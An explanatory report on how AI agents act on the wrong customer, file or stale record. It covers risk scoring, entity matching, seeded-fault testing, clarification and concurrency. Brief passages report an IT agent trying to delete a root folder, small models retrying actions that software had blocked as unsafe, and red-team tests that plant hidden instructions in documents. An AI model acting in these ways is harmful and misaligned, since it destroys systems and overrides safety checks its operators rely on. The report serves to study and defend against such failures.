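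The team then scores each failure for severity ($S$), occurrence ($O$) and lack of detectability ($D$), which rises as the failure becomes harder to notice. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) multiplies the three into a risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

The register below applies this to the refund agent. All the scores are invented and run from 1 to 5.

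| What goes wrong | Failure source | S | O | D | RPN | Possible control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cancels and refunds another customer with the same name | Wrong entity | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 | Require a customer number | Head of customer service |
| A colleague refunds the payment first, and the agent refunds it again | Stale information | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 | Check for refunds just before paying | Head of finance |
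| The agent closes the account and deletes its data | Inappropriate tool use | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 | Remove the setting | Subscription system manager |
| The payment tool times out after paying, and the agent repeats the call | Inappropriate tool use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 | Reject repeated refunds | Payment system manager |
| The agent refunds £4,000 instead of £40 | Excess permissions | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Cap refunds at the last payment | Head of finance |

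A team using FMEA would typically find the timeout, because a specific part fails. The mix-up between customers is easier to miss because no part is broken. The search correctly returns two people called Alex Chen, and the payment system pays the account it receives. A team could overlook the mix-up by examining only the tools, but should find it by treating "identify the customer" as a step that can fail.

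The multiplication is harder to defend than the rest of the method. The scores are ordinal, meaning that they put failures in order without showing how far apart they are. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. The ranking produced by multiplying the scores therefore depends partly on which numbers the company uses as labels. If the company relabels its severity scale from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, the order of severities stays the same, but the deleted account now scores $10 \times 2 \times 2 = 40$ and moves above the customer mix-up, which stays at 36.

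Multiplying the scores also lets a low score offset a high one. A constant nuisance with scores of 1, 5 and 4 gets the same total of 20 as a rare disaster with scores of 5, 1 and 4. Cut-offs make this worse. *ABCD* (2024), which uses the same five-point scales, gives an example in which any product up to 25 counts as low risk, and this would include the permanent deletion of a customer's data. ARC's thresholds would also exclude that risk, because its likelihood score of 2 is below the threshold of 3, even though its impact score is the highest possible.

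The company could avoid the worst of this by reviewing every failure with a severity of 5, however low its product. It should also use real frequencies where it has them. The medical paper's occurrence scale runs from below 0.01% to above 5%, a range of more than 500 to 1, which a score from 1 to 5 would reduce to 5 to 1. According to the paper, the scores are subjective because reliable data is often missing, and people from several professions should agree on them. For the refund agent, that would mean including someone from finance.

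### Testing with seeded faults

Testing can supply some of the missing data. In a seeded-fault test, the agent works in a simulated copy of its surroundings where testers have planted a problem. The subscription company could fill a test database with invented customers and connect it to a payment system that moves no money. It could then:

- add a second Alex Chen,
- run a script that refunds the payment after the agent has read the account but before it pays, or
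- make the payment tool pay and then report a timeout.

The testers compare the final state of the accounts with the correct result, rather than relying on the agent's closing message. In the duplicate-name test, the correct result may be that the agent asks the employee a question and issues no refund. Each test also needs a second version without the fault. Testers can then see whether the agent fails even without the fault, and whether it passes the original test only because it asks about everything.

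Ghosh and colleagues automate a version of this for attacks. One AI agent plants problems such as malformed values or a document with hidden instructions, and another checks the record of each run for wrong tool choices and unsafe values. They tried this on NVIDIA's research assistant and released more than 10,000 recorded runs, with and without defences. They found that a single language model didn't always judge a run correctly, and that requiring several to agree can reduce false alarms. The same arrangement should work for accidental faults. The false notices in EnvTrustBench and the missing records that Lin and colleagues tested are closer to what the subscription company needs.

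Suppose the agent picks the wrong customer in 5 out of 100 tests with duplicate names. That suggests an error rate of 5%, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 11%. The company in the earlier example gets 100 ambiguous requests a month, so it should expect about five wrong picks a month, with a range of two to eleven, before staff catch any. The tests can't measure how often ambiguous requests occur, because the testers put a duplicate name in every run, so that number has to come from the company's own records.

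Passing every test doesn't prove that the error rate is zero either. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of passing $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

An agent that passes 300 tests could therefore still fail about 1% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. That failure rate might be acceptable for a £40 refund but probably isn't for deleting an account. In that case, the company would do better to remove the setting than to run thousands of tests.

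Simulation also misses faults that nobody thought to plant. For example, testers who don't know about the bank transfers won't include one. Test data also tends to be tidier than real data, which may contain misspelt names, merged accounts and notes in the wrong field.

### What developers look for

Which risks are found therefore depends largely on what an agent's developers think to look for. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team, about the risks of their agents. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their own product and diagrammed one risk they had tried to reduce, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other.

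Developers most often raised concerns about inaccuracy (19 developers), actions that nobody could explain or trace (16), and leaks of personal data or intellectual property (14). Ten worried about the agent misusing or damaging the systems it was connected to. The security team had noticed one developer's IT agent "trying to find and delete root folder", the top-level folder that contains everything else on a computer. None of the study's categories specifically covers confused or outdated records, though developers may have had these in mind when they mentioned inaccuracy.

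When they ranked risks, the developers mainly considered what would hurt the product. Fourteen cited the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would use it, 12 failures in live use and 11 compliance with regulations. Lee and colleagues found that the developers paid less attention to wider effects, such as lost jobs. Developers who rank risks this way could also neglect the second Alex Chen, who never asked for anything and whose loss doesn't appear in any measure of the agent's performance. The version of STPA that Doshi and colleagues use helps correct this because it starts with everyone the agent affects.

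Developers also lacked methods for assessing risks. Nine said agents were too new for their organisations to have established practices or expertise, and one said there were "zero resources available". Ten had trouble assessing risks at all. A developer of a legal agent said there was almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct, and another couldn't get enough realistic examples from their client. Some doubted that controlled tests reflected live conditions.

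These numbers count the developers who brought up a topic in an open interview, so they probably understate how many share a concern. The study also covers a single company and recruited people who had already worked on agent risks, so developers elsewhere may well be less prepared.

Fifteen of the 35 said they had limited ownership of some risks, often because another team had built the part involved. One developer's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's makers did not consider a priority, so the developer's team had to find a way around it. The subscription company could easily have the same problem with duplicate names, because the team that builds the agent may have no authority over the customer database.

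## How does an agent come to act on the wrong person, file or account?

When an employee asks an agent to cancel Alex Chen's subscription, the agent has to work out which customer record the name refers to, a task computer scientists call *entity resolution*. A wrong-entity action can result from errors in the company's data, where two customers share one record or one customer has several. Even when the data is correct and up to date, the agent can match the name to the wrong record. It can also find the right customer number but change it while copying it into the tool call.

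### Errors already in the records

Suppose the subscription company joins its billing database to its support database. If the matching program merges two people called Alex Chen, the agent finds a single record and has no reason to ask which Alex Chen the employee means. A merged record usually looks like any other, so a more capable model would probably make the same mistake. If the program leaves one customer with two records, the agent may cancel one subscription while another keeps renewing, or repeat a refund that a colleague noted in the other record.

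The same object can also have a different name in each system. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes a temperature sensor with three names in three factory systems, which an agent treats as three separate sources of data. (Chethan works for Siemens Digital Industries Software, a vendor of factory software.)

To decide which records belong together, many matching programs use a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. The program compares two records field by field. For each field, $m$ is the probability that the two values agree if the records belong to the same person, and $u$ is the probability that they agree if the records belong to different people. The field then gets one of two weights:

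$$w_{\text{agree}} = \log_2\frac{m}{u}, \qquad w_{\text{differ}} = \log_2\frac{1-m}{1-u}$$

The program adds up the weights. A rare surname earns a larger weight than a common one, because fewer strangers share it.

In an invented example, a billing database and a support database each list the same 20,000 customers once. A billing record and a support record both have the name Alex Chen, but the birth dates differ.

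| Field | $m$ | $u$ | Result | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.95 | 0.01 | Agrees | 95 | +6.6 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | Agrees | 190 | +7.6 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.0001 | Differs | 0.03 | −5.1 |
| **Total** | | | | **about 540** | **+9.1** |

The records probably belong to two different people, even though this result is 540 times as likely if they belong to one person as if they belong to two. Each billing record has only one true match among 20,000 support records, so the odds of a match before looking at any field were 1 to 19,999. Multiplying by 540 raises the odds to about 0.027 to 1, a probability of less than 3%.

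If the support record had no birth date, the names alone would give a match probability of about 47%. If the birth dates agreed, it would be above 99.9%. Fellegi and Sunter use two thresholds. The program links pairs above the upper threshold, keeps pairs below the lower one separate, and sends those in between to a person. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen rates of false and missed links, this rule leaves the fewest pairs to review.

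Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent once we know whether the records match. This assumption fails for families, where a parent and child with the same name and address would score far too high.

### Right tool, wrong Alex

An agent faces a similar decision when it acts, except that it has to match a phrase to a record. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, separate the choice of tool from the choice of object. If $t$ is the tool the agent uses and $\hat{e}$ the entity it acts on, and $t^{\star}$ and $e^{\star}$ are the correct ones, then an action $a$ is an entity binding failure when

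$$t(a) = t^{\star} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{e}(a) \neq e^{\star}.$$

A request can mention several entities, as in "send Alex the latest launch document", and the agent fails if it gets any one of them wrong. Some requests are *truly ambiguous*, because neither the request nor the records show which entity the user means. Suresh Babu and Indukuri count any action on such a request as unsafe, even if the agent guesses correctly.

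Their remedy is an *action gate* between the agent's choice of a tool and its use:

1. The gate checks which entities the tool needs. An email needs a recipient, for example, but not necessarily an attachment.
2. It retrieves every plausible candidate for each phrase in the request.
3. It gives each candidate a score $s$ from 0 to 1 for how well it fits, and records the evidence.
4. It allows the call only if the best candidate, $\hat{e}$, scores high enough and is clearly ahead of the runner-up, $e_2$:

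$$s(\hat{e}) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad s(\hat{e}) - s(e_2) > \delta$$

Otherwise the agent defers by asking a question or handing the task back. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.2, and the two Alex Chens score 0.90 and 0.85. The best candidate passes the confidence condition but fails the margin condition, so the agent asks.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested six methods on 60 simulated tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. They ran each method on every task with five models (Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two Amazon Nova models), for a total of 300 runs per method. Four of the methods had to choose an action, while the other two could defer.

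| Method | Completed correctly | Wrong entity | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Show only tools relevant to the request | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Show only the tool needed next | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Retrieve candidates, then act | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Gate with tool filtering and recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

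None of the six methods chose the wrong tool, so a test that checked only the tool would have given them all full marks. The confidence gate prevented every wrong-entity action but deferred on more than two thirds of the tasks. In this experiment, the gate consisted of instructions telling the model to compare candidates, and no separate program calculated calibrated scores.

Most of the tasks were ambiguous by design, so the 26% isn't an estimate of how often agents pick the wrong entity at work. Direct execution failed in every run on truly ambiguous tasks and on tasks that depended on time, such as finding the right calendar event. It failed in 20% of runs where people shared a name or a name appeared in several systems, and never on the rest. The percentages imply that the tasks it failed in every run made up 13 of the 60 tasks and produced 65 of its 78 errors. It was bound to fail the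 truly ambiguous tasks because the agent had to act. All five models got every time-dependent task wrong, so those tasks may all contain the same trap, or the answer key may be debatable.

The gate asks more needless questions than its reported over-clarification rate of 0% suggests, because Suresh Babu and Indukuri count only questions on unambiguous tasks. Only 25 of the gate's 205 deferrals were on truly ambiguous tasks. In the other 180, the correct entity could be worked out, and in at least 127 of those the same model had completed the task when it acted directly.

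### When is the gate worth it?

Let $v$ be the value of a completed task, $c$ the cost of a wrong-entity action and $d$ the cost of a deferral. Over 300 runs, direct execution completed 222 tasks and made 78 wrong-entity errors, so it is worth $222v - 78c$. The gate completed 95 tasks and deferred on 205, so it is worth $95v - 205d$. The gate comes out ahead when

$$c > \frac{127v + 205d}{78} \approx 1.63v + 2.63d.$$

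If deferring an action causes no loss, the gate is worth using once the loss from a wrong action reaches about 1.6 times the value of a completed task. The break-even point rises to 1.9 times if each deferral loses a tenth of a completed task's value, and to 2.9 times if it loses half. For example, if a correct cancellation saves £5 of staff time and deferring is free, the gate is worth using when a wrong cancellation costs more than about £8.

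This calculation treats a deferred task as lost, but the employee may answer the question, and the agent can then finish the job. If every deferral ends that way and each question costs $q$, a deferral is worth $v - q$, and the condition becomes $c > 2.63q - v$. The gate would then be worth using even if mistakes did no harm, as long as a question cost less than 38% of the value of a completed task. The experiment stopped at the deferral, so we can't tell from it which assumption is closer to the truth.

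Adding clear requests wouldn't change the break-even, because both methods complete them. The mix of difficult requests matters much more. Direct execution made no errors on tasks with several document versions, similar accounts or near-duplicate records, so a gate could only reduce the number of those tasks completed. A company should measure which kinds of request its agent gets wrong before it adds a gate to every request.

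### What the search tool shows

The search tool also affects whether an agent notices a second Alex Chen. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 16 tasks, such as cancelling a flight reservation for a named person. They kept the request the same and changed what the search returned. The table shows how often agents went ahead with the irreversible action. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6.

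| What the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no warning | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a total of 2 | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Many of the earlier agents acted on the record they were given even though the search result showed a total of two. The newest models always opened the second record when they saw that total, and then did not act. When the search hid the second record, they were no more cautious than the others, because no model can tell from a single record whether the tool has left another out. The vague note stopped the newest models from acting even when only one record existed.

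Listing both records made a large difference here, but Suresh Babu and Indukuri found that showing agents the candidates didn't help. The results probably differ because their agents had to pick one, while the agents here could stop instead.

A user's false statement can make the problem worse. When users added that there was "only one" reservation, 18 of the earlier agents acted in 78% of runs where the search returned a count of two, compared with 65% without the statement. But agents became much more careful when users claimed that a folder or similar record was empty and the tool showed an item in it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents check claims about the record they are about to change but trust claims about other records.

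Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents would change the wrong customer's account, using an existing benchmark that simulates a shop's customer service. Its search tool returns the first customer with a given name and postcode. The original data has no duplicates, so they added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the tool returned the added customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed some of the added customer's data in more than 90%. Two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations.

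Listing both customers reduced changes to the wrong account, but agents then read both profiles and often disclosed the other customer's details. The best solution was a search tool that required a matching street address before returning anything. Agents then completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was no second customer, and never changed the wrong account. This result depends on the user being truthful and knowing the address. Anyone else who knew the address would also pass, so the shop would still have to verify the user's identity.

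The same paper's survey of 418 search tools suggests that real tools hide matches less often than the benchmark does. About two in five of the agent tools that limit their results give no sign that more exist, but nearly all of them return at least ten records. With a limit of ten, a search that matched two people named Alex Chen would show both, but an eleventh match would be left out.

### Identifiers that change in copying

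An agent can find the right Alex Chen, customer 10482, but write 10428 in the refund call. Models copy text by generating it piece by piece, not by duplicating it as a computer does with a file. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that their training rewards low average error and doesn't guarantee an exact copy.

A model seems to copy largely by finding where the last few characters occurred earlier and continuing from there. This works well on random text but can fail when those characters occur earlier more than once. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Under Repetition* that leading models copied random strings almost perfectly but sometimes stopped early or ran on when a string contained long repeated runs. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on repetitive strings made from two symbols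 in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer strings.

These strings had at least 128 symbols, and some had thousands. A customer number has perhaps five to ten digits, so neither experiment shows that current models often get customer numbers wrong.

This has reportedly happened with a longer identifier too. *Gpt-4.1-mini breaks the GUUIDs*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a small model that changed the ending of a 36-character identifier from "908ab1" to "908abf5". The letters "ab" also appeared earlier in the identifier, followed by "f5", so the model may have continued from the wrong place. That fits the explanation above, though one anecdote can't confirm it.

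The format of an identifier largely determines what happens when an agent miscopies it. A long random identifier with one wrong character almost certainly matches nothing, so the call fails. If customer numbers are consecutive, a number with one wrong digit probably belongs to another customer. A check digit, like the last digit of a bank card number, would catch any single wrong digit and nearly all swaps of neighbouring digits.

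Another option is to give the model short numbers and have software convert them back to the original identifiers. Boundary's *uuid swap*, a blog post from a company that sells developer tools, recommends this. Short numbers should be easier to copy, but if the agent sees records 1 to 20 and writes 7 instead of 8, the wrong number will still match a real record.

The harness can change a call on its way to the tool, so the model isn't always at fault. In a sample of 47,828 commands from live use, *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) found that Claude Code's command tool altered 12% of those containing code, escape sequences (codes for special characters) or long text. Judges who saw only the record of a run blamed the model for 95% of the failures, although the software between the model and the tool had caused more than half. Customer numbers are much simpler than code and should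 be altered less often, but a company that investigates a wrong number should compare what the model wrote with what the tool received.

An agent can also change values when it reports results. Hoang's *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* describes an AI travel agent that restated flight results with wrong times or missing rows, without any error message. An employee who relies on such a summary may then give the agent the wrong details for its next task.

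*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaced one value in the first tool call of a run with one that was wrong but valid in form, to test how far the error affected the rest of the run. In the 376 runs where the altered call went through, an automatic check found that the share with errors rose from 26% to 71%. Agents rarely recovered by noticing the odd result and repeating the call correctly.

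### Names of things that don't exist

A model can also make up an identifier. In Chethan's example, a user asks about faults at a factory's bonding station. The station's identifier is S4, but the agent searches for "BOND-1". The database returns no rows, and the agent reports that the station has no faults, although it had more than any other station on the line that week.

Chethan then tested one model, Qwen3-32B, on 72 tool calls and found that it invented 43% of the identifiers. When the tool accepted only identifiers from a fixed list, the rate necessarily fell to zero because the model could not enter any others. It could still have chosen the wrong identifier from the list, such as S3 instead of S4.

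Coding agents make similar mistakes with files and software. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent and found that about 8% of its tool calls relied on a false assumption, typically that a file, package or function existed. Four fifths of the runs had failed their task, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower. Most of these errors are at least visible when they happen. Shan and colleagues built a program that checks whether what a call relies on exists before the call runs, which takes about 1.5 milliseconds. The program missed roughly a quarter of the bad calls, but 94% of its warnings were right, and agents corrected about 95% of the bad calls it flagged.

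Software packages are a harder case because programmers install these ready-made pieces of code by name from public registries, which hold millions of names and let anyone add more. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave nearly 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named didn't exist. An earlier study of models from 2024 found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best models have therefore hardly improved, while open models may have caught up (Churilov tested only one). The models couldn't look anything up, so an agent with access to the registry should do better.

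All five models invented 104 of the same package names, and more than half of these were one character away from the name of a real package. A second model is therefore less useful for checking the first, since both may treat the same invented package as real.

Checking that a package is in the registry isn't enough either, because somebody may have registered the invented name. About 1% of the names in Churilov's study became real packages within six months, and attackers can register such names deliberately. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names that small models got wrong already existed as low-quality packages or lookalikes. Churilov counted only names that were missing from the registry at the time, so the study's rates understate how often a model names the wrong package. A wrong package that exists is more dangerous for an agent than a missing one, because the installation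 succeeds.

### When should an agent ask?

Agents often don't ask for clarification when they should. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came on average 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and halfway through Claude's, by which point an agent could already have cancelled the wrong subscription.

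*AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises earlier tests with similar results. In one, all ten models asked too few questions, and the problem grew as conversations got longer. In another, agents tended to make up missing values for tool calls. *AgentAbstain* itself pairs each task where the agent should hold back with a similar one where it should act, so an agent can't score well by asking every time.

Telling a model to ask doesn't reliably fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models with such instructions either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to help. They trained a model with two rewards instead. One depends on whether the request really was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how much the user's reply $r$ raises the probability of the correct answer $y$ to the request $x$, as judged by a separate,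 fixed model:

$$\text{gain} = \log p(y \mid x, r) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

A vague question earns little, because the reply hardly changes the probability.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) likewise has the agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty and improve its use of tools. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 software tasks with missing information and adds that users can't answer some questions. Too many questions waste the user's time and fill the prompt with irrelevant text.

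The stakes matter as well as the uncertainty. Suppose the agent's best candidate is right with probability $p$, and a question costing $q$ would settle the matter. Acting at once is worth $pv - (1-p)c$ on average, and asking is worth $v - q$. Asking is better when

$$q < (1-p)(v + c).$$

If a completed refund is worth £5, a wrong one costs £40 and a question costs £1, the agent should ask whenever it has more than about a 2% chance of being wrong. If it is only reading an account, and reading the wrong one costs nothing, the threshold rises to 20%.

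Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter rule that doesn't depend on $p$. For every assumption behind an action, the agent must have seen that it holds, have the user's decision on it, or tell the user about it while the action can still be undone. Under this rule the agent asks the user more questions. But a company would need trustworthy probabilities to use the cost formula, and the confidence gate had no calibrated scores to supply them. The strict rule seems better for deletions and payments, and the formula for actions that are easy to reverse.

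An agent's clarifying question has to distinguish between the possible targets. If two customers are named Alex Chen, asking "Do you mean Alex Chen?" is useless, but asking for the customer number would settle it. In the shop experiment, the two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of those changes followed an answer that fitted both customers, and none followed an answer that fitted only one.

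## What goes wrong when an agent acts on out-of-date information?

An agent can find the right Alex Chen, copy the customer number correctly and still repeat a colleague's refund because its information is *stale*, or no longer true. This can happen in four ways:

- **Outdated memory.** The agent has a note from March that Alex Chen wants receipts sent to a work address, but Alex changed jobs in June.
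- **Lagging copy.** The agent reads the account from a copy of the database that hasn't yet received the colleague's refund.
- **Change in the check-to-use gap.** The agent reads the current account, but the colleague issues the refund while the agent is still working. The gap is the time between reading a state and acting on it.
- **Outdated approval.** A manager approves the refund, then learns that Alex has already got the money back through the bank and withdraws the approval. The agent pays anyway.

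### Memories that stop being true

Many agents keep notes about a user or project from one session to the next. People rarely say when an old note has become wrong. For example, a user might mention a new job without asking the agent to change the address for receipts.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models notice such changes. They built 400 scenarios, each with an old statement by a user and a later one that makes it untrue without saying so. In some, both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, one fact affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. Chao and colleagues hid the two statements in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and asked three separate questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all.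 Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with these scores:

| Question | Example | Same fact changes | Related fact changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Ordinary request | Suggest a commute plan for this week. | 71% | 55% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | The user cycles every day, so write a maintenance plan. | 30% | 14% |

Its average was 55.2%, and GPT-5.4's was 15.7%. A model can detect that a memory is outdated and still fail to act on the update. In at least 21% of the scenarios where the same fact changed, Gemini identified the change when asked directly but didn't apply it when handling the ordinary request.

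Software that manages an agent's memory didn't solve this either. LightMem, the best existing memory system in the test, found the new statement for 77.5% of the requests that assumed the old fact, but the answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases. It had kept both the old and new statements without determining which was current.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that makes this decision when new information arrives. It checks related notes and marks each as current, outdated or unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain coming from direct questions and false assumptions. On ordinary requests, which are probably most of what an agent receives, it scored only 32% and 43%, worse than Gemini without any memory software.

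These scores don't show how often memories mislead agents in practice, because Chao and colleagues left out every case where the user states the change openly. Some of the expected inferences are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who has settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot, and the expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives there, though a sensible assistant might ask first.

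### Copies that lag behind

Large databases often keep several copies of the same data so that many programs can read it at once. A change reaches the main copy first and the others slightly later. An agent that double-checks an account may therefore get the same outdated answer twice.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, calls it a *split view* when two agents see different values of one record because they read different copies. Khan gives a machine-checked proof that two reads of the same version of a record always agree if both go to the main copy. The proof covers a simplified model with a single record, but the practical advice is that an agent should read from the main copy before it changes anything.

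*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on how an out-of-date copy of a record affects an agent's next decision. Software had blocked an unsafe action because the record had changed, and four small models then decided whether to try again. They retried in 48% of cases when they saw the out-of-date copy, and in 27% when they saw the current record with the same notice. Retrying was unsafe in every case, including those where the models saw the current record.

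### Why slow reasoning widens the gap

An ordinary program can read an account and change it within milliseconds, but an agent has to send what it read to a model and wait for the next tool call. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts this delay at 5 to 15 seconds per step for agents that use a web browser. The gap between reading and acting is longer if the agent checks something early in a task and acts on it ten steps later.

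Suppose that changes to a record arrive at random, at an average rate $\lambda$. The chance of at least one change during a gap of length $g$ is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda g}.$$

If an account changes once an hour on average, the chance that it changes between the agent reading it and acting on it is about 0.003% for a gap of a tenth of a second, 0.28% for 10 seconds and 8% for five minutes. Over 10,000 requests, an average of less than one, 28 and 800 requests would be affected, respectively. The real numbers may be higher, because changes tend to cluster. For example, Alex Chen's complaint might prompt both the agent and a colleague to open the account at the same moment.

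Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine pages they built and five real websites. Some pages changed their layout while the agent was choosing its next action, for instance by placing a pop-up over the button it was about to click. Others changed a value. On one page, the agent had to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it. Other pages had something that expired, such as a one-time password.

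All ten agents failed every test with a changed value or an expired state. Three of them handled layout changes because they select a button by its identity in the page's code, but this doesn't help when the price beside the button has changed. The other seven click on a position on the screen, even if a different element is there by then.

Jiang and colleagues then gave one agent a software check that watches the page while the model thinks and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. This cut the gap to about 0.13 seconds. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the check and in none with it, over ten runs of each. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference, presumably because the model can't see a change that happens after it has read the page.

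The pages built for these tests changed on a schedule, so the results show that agents are vulnerable but not how often they fail in ordinary browsing. A cancelled action also counted as a success, even if the user still had no ticket. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates, such as a refreshed advert, can also trigger the check.

### How many tasks have such a gap?

Most tasks that involve more than one tool call probably rely on information that could go out of date before the agent acts on it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap* (unrelated to the paper of almost the same name on refusals), examined 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, each with at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call assumed that something an earlier call had read was still true. Nothing changed during these tasks, so 56 of 66 is the share that could go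 wrong if something did.

Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, is named after the security term for this fault, "time of check to time of use". They tried three defences with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools found 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference solutions, and 14% in the agent's own plans.
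- Merging two calls into one tool cut the average time between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. These figures probably include only the vulnerabilities the monitor could detect, since people who labelled the plans by hand found most of them vulnerable. The merged tools are the most promising of the three, but they only work if the model has nothing to decide between the two calls. For example, a single tool could check whether someone has already refunded a payment and, if not, refund it. Handling a complaint would still take separate calls, because the model has to read the complaint and decide whether it deserves a refund.

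### Several agents, one record

Khan formally defines the same problem for agents that share data. In Khan's example, one agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for the 14th.

Let agent $i$ read a record at time $r_i$ and finish its own action at time $w_i$, and let another agent $j$ write to that record at time $w_j$. Khan calls the result *stale generation* if

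$$r_i < w_j < w_i \quad\text{and}\quad \text{value read by } i \neq \text{value written by } j.$$

Khan looked for this pattern in 300 sessions with GPT-4o agents. It appeared in 1% of sessions where the agents worked strictly one after another, 35% of those where three agents handled a support ticket with some overlap, and 100% of those where two agents read and edited the same document at once. Khan designed the workflows to differ in this way, so the rates show how much the division of work matters, not how common the problem is. Khan also reproduced a real case in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, where a fault let one update silently overwrite another.

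Two classic methods prevent this. A *lock* stops anyone else from changing the record until the agent has finished. *Validation* lets everyone keep working, but rejects the agent's write if something the agent read has since changed. In Khan's tests, locks raised token use by up to 1.6 times with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Validation added about 8% in one workflow and no measurable amount in the others. Locks also make colleagues wait while the model runs, so they are a poor choice for an agent's whole task.

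The definition also covers changes that make no difference to the agent's decision, such as a corrected spelling in the notes field when the agent is booking a flight. Khan checked how often the new value would have altered what an agent did, and the answer ranged from never to always, depending on the agent's role.

### Approvals that no longer fit

An approval can be correct when someone gives it and wrong by the time the agent uses it. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured this in *Approved Too Late*, using simulations of five systems that adjust themselves, such as a wireless network that changes its own settings. A fixed rule approved each action, which took effect eight simulation steps later. By then, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals had become invalid, even though no attacker was involved.

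They reduced this to between 0% and 1.8% by giving each approval its own expiry time:

$$\text{valid steps} = \frac{\text{distance from the safety limit}}{\text{average recent change per step}}$$

Suppose a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets, currently loses 6%, and that rate has recently changed by about one percentage point per step. The rate could reach the limit in four steps, so an approval would last only that long, and the system would use a safe fallback instead of an action due in eight steps. A sudden jump could still take the rate past the limit sooner than estimated. The method also needs a quantity that drifts towards a limit, so it cannot be used for yes-or-no facts, such as whether a colleague has already refunded Alex Chen.

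Faster approval doesn't always help either. In two of the five systems, the verdict on nearly half of all proposed actions had changed after a single step, and the figure hardly rose after that. (This counts changes in both directions, including actions that became acceptable.)

Someone can also withdraw an approval without changing the record it concerns. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release whose approval is then revoked. The software hasn't changed, so a check for changes passes and the release goes ahead.

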